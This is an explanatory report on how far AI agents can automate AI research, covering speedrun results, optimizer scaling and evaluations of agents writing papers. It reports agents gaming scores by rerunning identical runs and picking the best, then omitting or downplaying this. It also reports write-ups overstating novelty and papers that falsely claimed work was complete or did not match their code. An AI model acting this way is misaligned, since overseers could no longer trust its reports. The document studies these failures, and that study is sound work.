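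At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would cut training time by about 4%, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8. The agents tested inefficiently, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. Without the cost of experiments, a $10,000 run would have cost $1,000–$3,000, while a person would have needed about $3,750 to get the same 1.5%. So agents may already be the cheaper way to get the first small improvement, though METR doubts that a cheaper harness would let them find many more.

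The horizon also depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Cost of a 1% cut by a person | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Between the second and third rows, human work becomes four times as expensive and the horizons grow about fourfold, because the agents' progress has nearly stopped by then and a person needs four times as much money to match it. In the first row, the agents are still on their first experiments when a person overtakes them, and the order of the two models reverses. The $14,400 figure comes from extending the curve past the $10,000 limit on METR's runs.

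The true human cost is probably above $2,500, which would lengthen the horizons. But counting only changes the maintainer would merge shortens them, to roughly $2,000 for Opus 4.8 and $1,200 for GPT-5.5 at METR's rate.

The starting point seems to matter more than any of these adjustments. In Prime Intellect's August study, Opus 4.8 cut the number of steps by 8.3% in three days with eight chips. Starting from record 78, it cut the time by only 1.5%, although it had four times as many chips and more days. Steps and seconds are different measures, but record 78 included nearly two years of improvements, a few of them by agents. A frontier lab's training code has probably had even more attention.

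But the models in METR's runs are no longer the strongest. In August, Fable 5 saved about twice as many steps as Opus 4.8. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar difference in a contest to train an image classifier quickly. Fable added new changes to a leading solution from the company Hiverge. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve that solution, so they started from an older one by Keller Jordan. Most of their gains came from cutting training from 10.5 passes through the images to between 9 and 9.75.

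The public records showed no general speedup by the summer of 2026. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined seven long-running optimization problems, including the NanoGPT speedrun, image classification, file compression and the chess program Stockfish. None had a clear change in its rate of progress, even though AI had contributed to the NanoGPT and image-classification records. METR found clear changes in mathematics and in the discovery of software vulnerabilities. Its data end before Brunborg's sixfold speedup in October, which would be an obvious break in the NanoGPT series.

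### Inventing a training method

The speedruns reward any change that improves the score, even a familiar one. Epoch AI's InnovationEval, from October 2026, set a harder task. Agents had scores to work with, but to succeed they had to come up with a new training method as good as one people had recently invented. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the results.

The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a form of post-training in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. With 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access, each had to develop a new post-training method that beat a strong existing one. The agents had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

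GPT-5.6 Sol's method initially appeared to achieve 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also made training much slower. Owen and Bye lowered the figure to 15% after comparing the methods at similar training times and leaving out gains that came from breaking the task's rules. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying existing methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. The agent had nearly twice as many chip-hours as in the run that closed 82% of the speedrun's gap, so a smaller total budget can't explain the failure.

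Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and choosing the best. This raises the reported score even if the method does nothing. If a run's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true value. The agents' reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns.

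The write-ups also gave long descriptions of the new mechanisms, which did very little, and barely acknowledged the earlier methods behind them. Owen and Bye point out that people would have to check every result, which cancels some of the benefit of using agents. A scorer can do some of this checking. Prime Intellect's test, with its fixed set of eight seeds, would have caught the lucky reruns, but it could not have detected the false impression of novelty.

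By the time Epoch AI finished the study, newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in connection with its method, but it had searched the code for that name. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO and abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. Even when Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, the model didn't match the original result. So the agents had trouble both coming up with ideas and making a known idea work.

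InnovationEval tests agents against SDPO, a method already known to be successful when Epoch AI picked it. Many human researchers with 3,000 chip-hours would also have failed to invent anything as good. The study covers only this one invention and has no human attempts for comparison, so it is better evidence that agents can't yet invent a strong method on demand than that they are worse at it than a typical researcher. The agents' failure to reproduce SDPO with the paper in hand is harder to excuse, because a competent researcher would expect to manage that.

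### Where a score stops helping

Hill-climbing works best when each part of a solution improves the score by itself. The best recipes in Prime Intellect's studies were mostly combinations of separate components, so an agent could add one, see a small gain and look for the next. But a new training method may do worse than the old one until somebody has fixed the bugs, retuned the learning rate and found which other parts need to change. A researcher who goes by the score alone will drop it before then.

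This fits several of the failures. Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO, which was known to work, because its first attempts scored badly. In the May study, Prime Intellect saw agents reject new optimizers after trying them without retuning basic settings such as the learning rate. SOAP was one of the ideas they dropped too early, and a form of it later became part of both agents' best recipes. Fable 5 did get past a small obstacle of this kind in August, by combining changes that were harmful on their own. Inventing SDPO probably required persisting through many more bad results.

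The time each experiment takes may be another part of the explanation. A post-training experiment usually takes longer than a ten-minute speedrun attempt, so the agents in InnovationEval probably had fewer tries. Giving agents many more attempts at the same invention would help separate the two explanations. If they still failed, the cause would be more how they choose and develop ideas than how many attempts they get.

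Agents have also improved more on tasks with a score than on tasks without one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements of the length of tasks agents can complete, based on how long the tasks take a person. According to the paper's full title, these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. It also reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at judgment than at coding.

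In one of the new tasks, models had to design an evaluation of AI models that METR's researchers would find useful. The researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Two tasks can't represent all research judgment, and grading philosophical arguments differs from choosing a training experiment. But there is a plausible reason why models would do worse on tasks like these. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is vaguely defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a lab chooses a new research direction.

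## Do gains on a small, cheap score carry over to frontier training?

A lab can't afford to test hundreds of changes with full frontier training runs. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that OpenAI spent about $480 million on final training runs in 2024. Researchers therefore test changes to pre-training on much smaller models and hope that the gains carry over.

Much of the dispute about the labs depends on how often small-scale gains carry over to frontier training. If they usually do, agents that hill-climb on small models can already do a large part of pre-training research. If many don't, the cheap metric covers only the first stage, and someone still has to decide which gains are worth an expensive test.

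### Scaling curves

Researchers rarely rely on a single small model. They train several sizes with the old recipe and several with the new one, then fit a curve of loss against compute to each set. The simplest form is

$$L(C) = A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $L$ is the validation loss, $C$ is the compute used for training, and $A$ and $\alpha$ come from the fit. They then convert the improvement into compute by asking how much more of it the old recipe would need to reach the same loss. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write this gain as a function $f(C)$: the new recipe with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old one with compute $C$. If $f$ stays constant as $C$ grows, the gain carries over.

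*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) uses this procedure to compare Muon, the optimizer from the speedruns, with AdamW, the standard version of Adam. The two curves had nearly the same $\alpha$, about 0.05, and AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach the same loss.

Because $\alpha$ is so small, a 2% change in loss can mean a 40% change in the estimated compute, as Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. A badly chosen learning rate can therefore create or hide the whole gain.

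A real gain at small scale can turn into a loss at larger scale. Take a hypothetical change that helps the smallest model as much as 1.4 times the compute would, and suppose this factor falls by 10% with each tenfold increase in compute. The smallest run costs $1,000.

| Cost of one run | What the change is worth | Effect on the loss ($\alpha$ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1.40 times the compute | −1.7% |
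| $10,000 | 1.26 | −1.1% |
| $100,000 | 1.13 | −0.6% |
| $1 million | 1.02 | −0.1% |
| $10 million | 0.92 | +0.4% |

At the largest size, $1.4 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.92$, so the lab would need about 9% more compute than with the original recipe.

Someone who tests only the smallest size will keep the change. Runs at the two smallest sizes could reveal the decline, if the tuning is careful enough to tell a 1.7% improvement from a 1.1% one, but they would not settle what happens at the largest size. If the true decline is 5% per step, the factor is still 1.14 at the largest size, and if it is 15%, the factor is only 0.73. Narrowing this down takes runs with and without the change at the third and fourth sizes, which cost $200,000 and $2 million a pair. Making 700 attempts, as Karpathy's agent did on its small model, would cost $700 million at the fourth size, even though the scoring would still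 be automatic.

### Do faster optimizers stay faster?

Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on optimizers. Developers of new optimizers had claimed that they train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of them with AdamW on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Many of the claims relied on comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast.

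The team tuned each optimizer separately, changing one hyperparameter at a time and keeping the new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. After tuning, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. On the largest model, the best ones, including Muon, were only about 1.1 times as fast and no longer improved benchmark results. A curve fitted to these runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

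If data grows in proportion to model size, the largest of these models takes about 85 times as much compute as the smallest. The advantage therefore shrank by roughly 10% per tenfold increase in compute, as in the invented example. Rankings also changed within a run as the learning rate came down towards the end, so stopping long runs early to save money can lead to choosing the wrong optimizer.

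Qiu and colleagues had a different explanation for the shrinking gains, based on how researchers choose settings for large models. The best learning rate and weight decay change as a model gets wider. Tuning them directly on a large model takes too much compute, so researchers tune a smaller model and use a rule to adjust the settings for the larger one. With the right rule for each optimizer, Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When Muon's settings were adjusted by a rule that suits AdamW, its speedup over AdamW on the largest model fell below 1.1 times.

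If Qiu and colleagues are right, the optimizers kept their advantage at larger scale but needed different settings. They tested a wide enough range of model sizes for the result to count as evidence, since a 10% decline per tenfold increase in scale would have reduced the advantage from 1.4 to about 1.17. But their largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters.

In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained a model with 72 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active for any one token, on a trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW while processing twice as many tokens per step. This makes Wen and colleagues' forecast for 7 billion parameters look too pessimistic, but NVIDIA used far more data per active parameter, and Wen and colleagues had found that Muon's advantage grows with more data.

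The benchmark results were more mixed than the loss. The model trained with Muon averaged higher than the AdamW model on coding (63.5 vs. 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 vs. 84.0). The Muon run also used a different batch-size schedule, so the optimizer may not explain all of the difference.

Labs have meanwhile used Muon for their own large runs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using it for most of the model because the model learns faster and trains more stably, and keeping AdamW for a few parts such as the token embeddings. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a refinement that updates each attention head separately. Like Muon's earlier use in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, this is strong evidence that gains on a small score can carry over to frontier training. It is better evidence that Muon works at scale than of how much it saves, since a lab has little reason to train the same frontier model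 again with a different optimizer.

### Problems that appear only in larger models

SOAP, the optimizer that several agents in the speedrun studies rejected too early, had a problem that a small model would not have revealed. It processes each gradient using statistics from earlier ones, and the standard version saves time by refreshing part of this calculation only every ten steps or so. When Khona and colleagues used it with very large batches, the loss of a 621-million-parameter model oscillated at first and then settled down, but at 8 billion parameters the same oscillation ruined the training run. Refreshing that part at every step, with the current gradient included, solved the problem. After further changes, SOAP did slightly better than Muon.

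Muon also needed adjusting. In the speedrun, it equalizes the strengths of an update's directions by applying a formula five times. Jordan's original formula multiplies a very small strength by about 3.4 each time, or about 485 over all five, so a direction that starts at 0.0002 reaches only about 0.1 instead of the intended 1.

Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, measured these strengths in models of 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters. When a model is ten times larger, the strengths are a little over half as large in most layers and about a ninth as large in some late layers. Extrapolating from this, the team expects five rounds to be too few for those late layers at frontier scale. DeepSeek-V4 uses ten rounds, and NVIDIA's experiments used 16. In the speedrun, extra rounds mostly add time, so an agent optimizing that score has a reason to avoid them.

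Pre-training loss can also be misleading, because people use models after further training. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, pre-trained models of 30 to 600 million parameters with Muon and with AdamW, then fine-tuned them on four datasets, in nearly 600 pre-training runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs. Muon had the lower pre-training loss at every data budget. But with enough pre-training data, the AdamW models learned more of the new material during fine-tuning and forgot less of the old.

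The switch came earlier in larger models. When the team fine-tuned on mathematics questions, AdamW became the better optimizer at 320 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and at only 10 for the largest. A common rule of thumb for efficient training is about 20. If the trend continued, AdamW would be the better choice for almost any large model that a lab plans to fine-tune, yet the labs have adopted Muon. The trend may not hold for models hundreds of times larger, or the labs' much longer post-training may remove the difference. A direct test would be to train two frontier-sized models, one with each optimizer, and post-train both.

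### Improvements that grow with scale

Gains can also increase with scale, in which case tests on a small model understate their importance. Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain an estimate that better algorithms had made pre-training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of that estimate, had found little sign that algorithms changed the scaling exponents, which would mean that an improvement multiplies efficiency by about the same factor at every size.

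Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. For most improvements, the increase was less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM (an older design that reads text one token at a time) with the transformer, predicts a total factor of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9. An agent that tests each change separately and combines the gains could overestimate its progress in the same way.

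The team then compared the transformer with the LSTM at several sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a fairly high loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. The curves imply a factor of 352 when extended to 2023 compute budgets. A second improvement, a better split of compute between model size and data, added a factor of 3.7. These two improvements account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold gain that the team could reconstruct. The improvements whose value didn't depend on scale contributed only a factor of 2.6.

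That second improvement corrected earlier small-scale research. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted scaling curves and concluded that extra compute should go mostly into larger models. In 2022 the DeepMind team that trained Chinchilla found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. In the meantime, developers had trained large models on too little data. Later work traced much of the disagreement to choices that distort results on small models, such as which parameters to count.

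The 88% is less certain than it looks. Gundlach and colleagues' own models had at most 29 million parameters, so the figure for 2023 depends on a very long extrapolation, and the reliability of such extrapolation is itself in question. The two improvements still made up most of the gain when the team changed the difference between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents by 25% in either direction. The team did not test datasets.

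If the finding is roughly right, it has mixed implications for hill-climbing. The transformer was already far better than the LSTM on tiny models, so a small-scale score would have been enough to justify keeping it, though not to show how much it would matter. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms might do worse at small scale and better at large scale. A loop that keeps only what improves the small-scale score would discard them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that if progress favors large scale in this way, better algorithms from automated research couldn't be used until the necessary compute was available.

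### How small can the models be?

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that researchers gave up on very small models too soon. They found a usable scaling curve starting from models of 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on one chip, but only after a lot of tuning. No curve was visible with 4 combinations of hyperparameters per model size, and the curve was rough with 64 and accurate only with 256.

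Small models need so much tuning because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Larger models work well with a wider range of settings, which helps with the final increase in size. *Small-Scale Experiments* also shows that when data grows with the model, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

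The team tried the method on the question of where to put the normalization layers in a transformer, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. The field had taken nearly three years to settle this question. The team reached the same answer with about as much compute as five training runs of a billion-parameter model. Agents could do most of this work, since it consists of hundreds of short runs that each produce a score.

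They would have had more trouble with the last step. The two curves gave different winners at large scale depending on the assumed lowest possible loss, and the small-model data could not show which assumption was right. Lourie and colleagues chose the design that was easier to tune and performed better within the range they had measured. The team says that small-scale work "requires judgment", and recommends running several separate checks rather than picking whichever curve ends lowest.

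Other results are more encouraging. In *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026), searching for settings on models of 100 and 500 million parameters took 92% less compute than searching directly on an 8-billion-parameter model. The changes from Karpathy's autoresearch also carried over to a model twice as deep. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the compute.

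However, predicting how well one recipe will do is easier than choosing between two. A forecast within 1% of the true loss is very useful for planning a run. But with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 1% difference in loss corresponds to about a 20% difference in compute, which is more than many improvements save. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* also stresses that small runs alone can't show whether their results will hold at scale, so someone has to check with larger runs.

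Loss is not a fair way to compare models trained on different data, as Karpathy found with nanochat's new dataset. Lourie and colleagues rely on the finding that models with the same loss have similar abilities, but this holds only if the models train on the same data. Li and colleagues' results suggest that even then it may fail after fine-tuning. Scores on individual tasks also often scale erratically. Comparing loss, the best method for testing architectures and optimizers, is therefore weakest for datasets, where some of the largest gains may be.

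### Where the lab can test the real thing

Some improvements don't have to carry over from a smaller model. Engineers who speed up the service that answers users can test each change on the finished model. When a change speeds up training without altering the calculation, a few steps on the full-size model are enough to show the gain, though those steps occupy the full cluster.

Post-training used to be closer to this case than pre-training. Wen and colleagues note that pre-training accounted for over 95% of the cost of training DeepSeek V3, so its developers could have repeated the later stages for far less than the whole run. That advantage shrinks as labs spend more on reinforcement learning.

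### The OpenRSI Index

Most tests of research agents use much less compute than a lab would use. The language-model training task in Vals AI's *rsi index* allows 24 hours on one H100 chip. According to Prime Intellect, OpenAI gives agents one H100 for less than a day on its version of the NanoGPT speedrun, and Anthropic's internal test of automated AI research doesn't use a graphics processor.

In September 2026, a group led by the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and an Amazon lab previewed the OpenRSI Index, which is meant to score agents at a larger scale. Agents start from a published human recipe and try to beat it on a fixed scorer. The preview describes three sample tasks, which the organizers may still change:

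- **Pre-training:** designing an optimizer, with 18,432 H100-hours per run.
- **Post-training:** reinforcement learning on a model with 122 billion parameters, with 20,864 H100-hours.
- **Image generation:** training on 10 million images, with 5,815 H100-hours.

At $3 an hour, one attempt by an agent at the pre-training task would cost about $55,000 in compute. That is 11 times as many chip-hours as Fable 5 used in its record run for Prime Intellect. The task tests each optimizer on models of six sizes:

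| Parameters | H100-hours for one training run | Runs the whole budget would buy |
|---|---|---|
| 550 million | 17.6 | 1,047 |
| 837 million | 27.6 | 667 |
| 998 million | 31.0 | 594 |
| 1.4 billion | 302.5 | 60 |
| 1.9 billion | 286.2 | 64 |
| 2.5 billion | 2,932.1 | 6 |

Training all six models once takes about 3,600 hours, so the budget covers only five complete tests. From the smallest model to the largest, the calculation required (parameters times tokens) grows about 30-fold, and the chip time grows even more. Over that range, the advantage of the change in the invented example would fall from 1.4 to 1.2 times the compute. Testing at six sizes could therefore reveal that an optimizer's advantage is fading, but not whether the optimizer eventually does harm. Training even the largest of the six takes less than 1% of the calculation in NVIDIA's biggest comparison.

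The budget also lets agents hill-climb through hundreds of ideas on the smallest model but test only a few on the largest. They have to choose which few before seeing how those ideas score there, a choice the speedruns mostly don't require.

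## Which research decisions have no score, and how do agents handle them?

A score does not settle several of the choices between a proposal and a frontier training run, including which ideas are worth testing on a larger model. Others come up in a hypothetical case where a lab uses reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks. When the model fails a task, the training signal shows only that it failed. A researcher suspects that the model would learn faster if it also trained on an explanation of each mistake. The lab already measures the share of held-out coding tasks that the trained model solves, so a program can use that score to compare versions of the method once they exist.

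### Choosing the question and the metric

A researcher first has to decide whether an idea is worth her time. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, an essay by a researcher, explains that it is hard to train models to make this choice because evidence about whether an idea was good is sparse and arrives long after someone had the idea.

In *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) says he helped set up AI Frontiers, a Microsoft research group of about 50 people, because one person with a clever idea was too slow and couldn't build baselines strong enough to show that the idea was worth pursuing. A lab in that position has to assign several people to an idea before it has a convincing score. Langford recalls that disagreements were sometimes hard to resolve and that compute was often very scarce.

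More compute could replace much of this choice. One attempt at OpenRSI's pre-training task has a compute budget of roughly $55,000. At that price per idea, a lab could test 1,000 ideas for $55 million, about 1% of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute outside final training runs in 2024. Agents can now write most of the code. The essay also predicts that labs will use reinforcement learning on the whole process from idea to result, so that models learn which ideas tend to work.

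This would work best for ideas that take days to test, because slow projects produce few examples to learn from. Testing against a coding score also can't show whether the lab should be working on coding at all.

Somebody also has to keep checking the metric. Suppose the share of solved tasks climbs for two weeks. The model may have learned from the explanations to write better code, or to guess what the tests check. The researcher could find out by reading some of the solutions, then add hidden tests that catch the guessing.

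A lab can also check an automatic score against a measure that takes more work to collect. For example, programmers could rate the work of 20 models, and a program could check whether the score ranks the models in the same order. If it does, the lab can rely on the score for a while. But once agents have optimized hard against the score, new models may differ from those 20 in exactly the ways it doesn't measure, and the programmers would have to rate models again.

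### Reading a failed result

If the method scores no better than the old one, the idea may be wrong, but the code may also have a bug, the learning rate may be too high, or the explanations may be poor. The same ambiguity arises in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), where agents build benchmarks for other agents. A low score there is weak evidence that a task is hard, because a broken task or a faulty grader can also produce a low score.

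Repeated attempts help. Suppose that 20% of ideas like this one are good, that any single implementation of a good idea works 30% of the time, and that a bad idea never works. After $n$ independent failures, the chance that the idea is good is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.7^n}{0.2 \times 0.7^n + 0.8}.$$

One failed implementation lowers it only from 20% to 15%, while five independent failures lower it to 4%. A lab with enough agents could therefore have them implement every idea five times and avoid much of the guesswork. But the failures may not be independent, because copies of one model may all make the same mistake, as when several of Prime Intellect's agents dropped the SOAP optimizer too early.

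If early versions fail, the researcher has to decide when to give up. The score measures how much the method has improved so far, but not how much another month of work would improve it. Labs can replace some of this judgment with a rule, such as starting 64 ideas on small budgets, dropping the worse half, doubling the budget for the rest and repeating. The rule is cheap and doesn't require research taste, but it favors ideas that work early. It would probably have eliminated SDPO, which Fable 5.1 also dropped.

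Agents have similar trouble choosing the next experiment in biology, where most experiments are too slow for hill-climbing. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records that real drug-discovery and genomics labs had at 20 decision points and asked for the next step. The two best agents met only about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the labs' actual decisions. The agents interpreted past experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge they needed. So a checklist of hints might replace some of the judgment, if someone can write it before knowing the answer.

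### Combining changes and committing a large run

Suppose the method works, and nine other changes also look promising. Each of the ten can be included or left out, which gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible recipes. With five-minute runs at 25 cents each, trying them all would cost $256, so on tiny models compute can replace judgment almost completely. At $10,000 a run, it would cost about $10 million. At frontier scale, the lab can try one recipe, perhaps two, and has to guess whether gains that added up on small models will still add up.

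The last decision is whether to use the method in the next frontier run. Suppose the run costs $50 million and the method would save 10% of that, or $5 million. If it makes training unstable halfway through, the lab loses $25 million. The expected saving exceeds the expected loss only if the chance of failure is below one in six, since $\frac{1}{6} \times 25 = \frac{5}{6} \times 5$. Trial runs at intermediate sizes can help estimate that chance, but the lab has completed few frontier runs that show how often a method fails after passing those trials.

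A new method also needs chips that could be used to train a bigger model. Langford writes that from a business perspective, returns to scale are far more predictable than returns to research. He disagrees with Microsoft's AI leadership, which he says favors scaling over research, but his observation explains why a cautious manager might turn down a good idea with a good score.

### Two unpublished papers

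A real research project can involve most of these decisions at once. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two such projects using a method they call shadow evaluation. They give an agent the main question of a strong paper that is not yet public, so the agent can't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who have already spent months on the question, then grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

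Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The Personas paper asked whether changes to a language model's weights can separate its personality into traits and control each one. The TabPFN paper sought an alarm for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when changes in the data make the model less accurate, and it has to work before anyone knows the right answers for the new data.

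Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw. It had $3,000 to spend on model use, separate GPU credits, and web access. It could send drafts to a reviewing agent that saw only the finished PDF, and to three outside AI review tools. Apart from setup, people stepped in to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline from five days to six, and ask for more readable writing.

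The agents completed all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, though they found the opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. They also liked a few minor findings, including that training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not make it broadly harmful.

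| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN attempt, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, then concluded that no such signal could work. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas attempt, doubted the agent's metric. The agent had trained models on text typical of a trait, such as formality, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it, so a model could score well by learning little more than the vocabulary.

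### What the logs showed

The agents started with their most ambitious hypotheses but tested them on small datasets, which they had often written by hand or generated. Tests that small can easily miss a real effect. When a test found nothing, the agent treated the hypothesis as refuted and moved on to a less ambitious one, so it ended up with its weakest ideas.

The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and, with over 100 hours left, settled on writing a paper about why they don't work. The Personas agent had planned to spend up to 48 hours comparing three methods, but chose the first after about five hours because it had given some positive results. It later dropped its planned main claim after one early test found no effect. The team had told both agents to explore for a minimum time because agents in pilot runs had also settled too early.

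The AI reviewers could have corrected this. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. For instance, it pointed out that the Personas agent had picked its traits by hand. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the papers were honest but had little substance. They ran some further experiments but didn't question the basic design or start again. This was partly because the reviews listed fatal flaws among many small ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside tools.

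Neither agent spent half of its $3,000. One declared the project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learn from text written by people, who work much more slowly. The agents also lost track of instructions over time. Both final papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

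The team then gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness, with the same limits on time and money. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending its $3,000 in a little over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It went through many hypotheses and began testing one at a larger scale only after most of the money was gone. It found a real dataset that had changed over time, whereas Claude had relied mostly on artificial changes. But the team said its experiments were still too small and it contributed nothing new.

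### How far can two cases go?

Kirgis and colleagues concede that two papers are a small sample and may not represent other kinds of AI research. Their five runs, including two pilots, failed in similar ways, but four of the five used the same model and harness. The study also had no human comparison, and few researchers could write an acceptable NeurIPS paper in six days, even if they could code as fast as an agent. The setup required each agent to produce a paper, which may have pushed it towards writing up a negative result when it had nothing better.

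The graders may have been biased, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had their own preferred answers. Africa, for example, complained in a side comment that the Personas attempt missed the point of his team's paper. Stephan Rabanser, a member of the team that ran the experiment, had also co-written the original TabPFN paper and helped review the agents' work. However, bias can't explain the extra page or the hand-picked traits, and AI reviewers that saw only the PDF raised similar objections. I therefore trust the rejections more than the exact scores.

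The harness may have caused some of these problems. A bug in OpenClaw forced 19 restarts across the two main runs, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. A reader of the summary by Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argued that budgeting, keeping notes and deciding when work is good enough may depend on the harness as much as on the model. The run in Codex makes it unlikely that a single bad harness explains the problems, though the team spent less time adapting Codex. After the pilots, the team also had Claude Fable 5 try to improve OpenClaw's instructions, with little success. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on single examples, much as the research agents had.

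Kapoor and Narayanan are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the experiment's design and the reading of the logs. They recruited coauthors with other views and published the reviews and most of the evidence. Before the experiment, the median forecast among twelve collaborators was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept. Most also expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, which was too pessimistic. The coauthors still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or couldn't abandon an early conclusion.

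### Fifteen more open problems

A larger experiment found many of the same habits. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents 15 open problems, mostly in physics, chemistry, materials science and quantum computing. For each problem, a scientist proposed a follow-up to an existing paper and listed the conditions the follow-up had to meet. The agents could read these conditions and had no time limit. The team relaunched them up to five times if their work was incomplete.

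None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed a check for honesty and traceable results. In 90 cases the paper didn't match its code, and in 68 it falsely described work as complete.

The zero makes the agents look worse than they were, because missing one item was enough to fail. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, passed 84% of the items specific to each problem. If a problem had 20 such items and each passed independently, an agent with that pass rate would pass all of them about 3% of the time. Many submissions also failed on paperwork, with 128 lacking adequate versions of the required files or records, while 83 missed the scientific targets. GPT-6 Astra also judged the submissions, so its lead over the other models is less certain than its failure to meet the standard.

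The team read the logs of 64 submissions. In 58, the agent had accepted a weak check as proof that its work was complete or correct. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of methods at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then built its completion checker from the faulty schedule, so the checker showed all 41 runs as done. In 34 submissions, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and wrote up the shortfall instead of fixing it. These write-ups were much like the caveats in the shadow evaluations.

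### When agents have to build the metric

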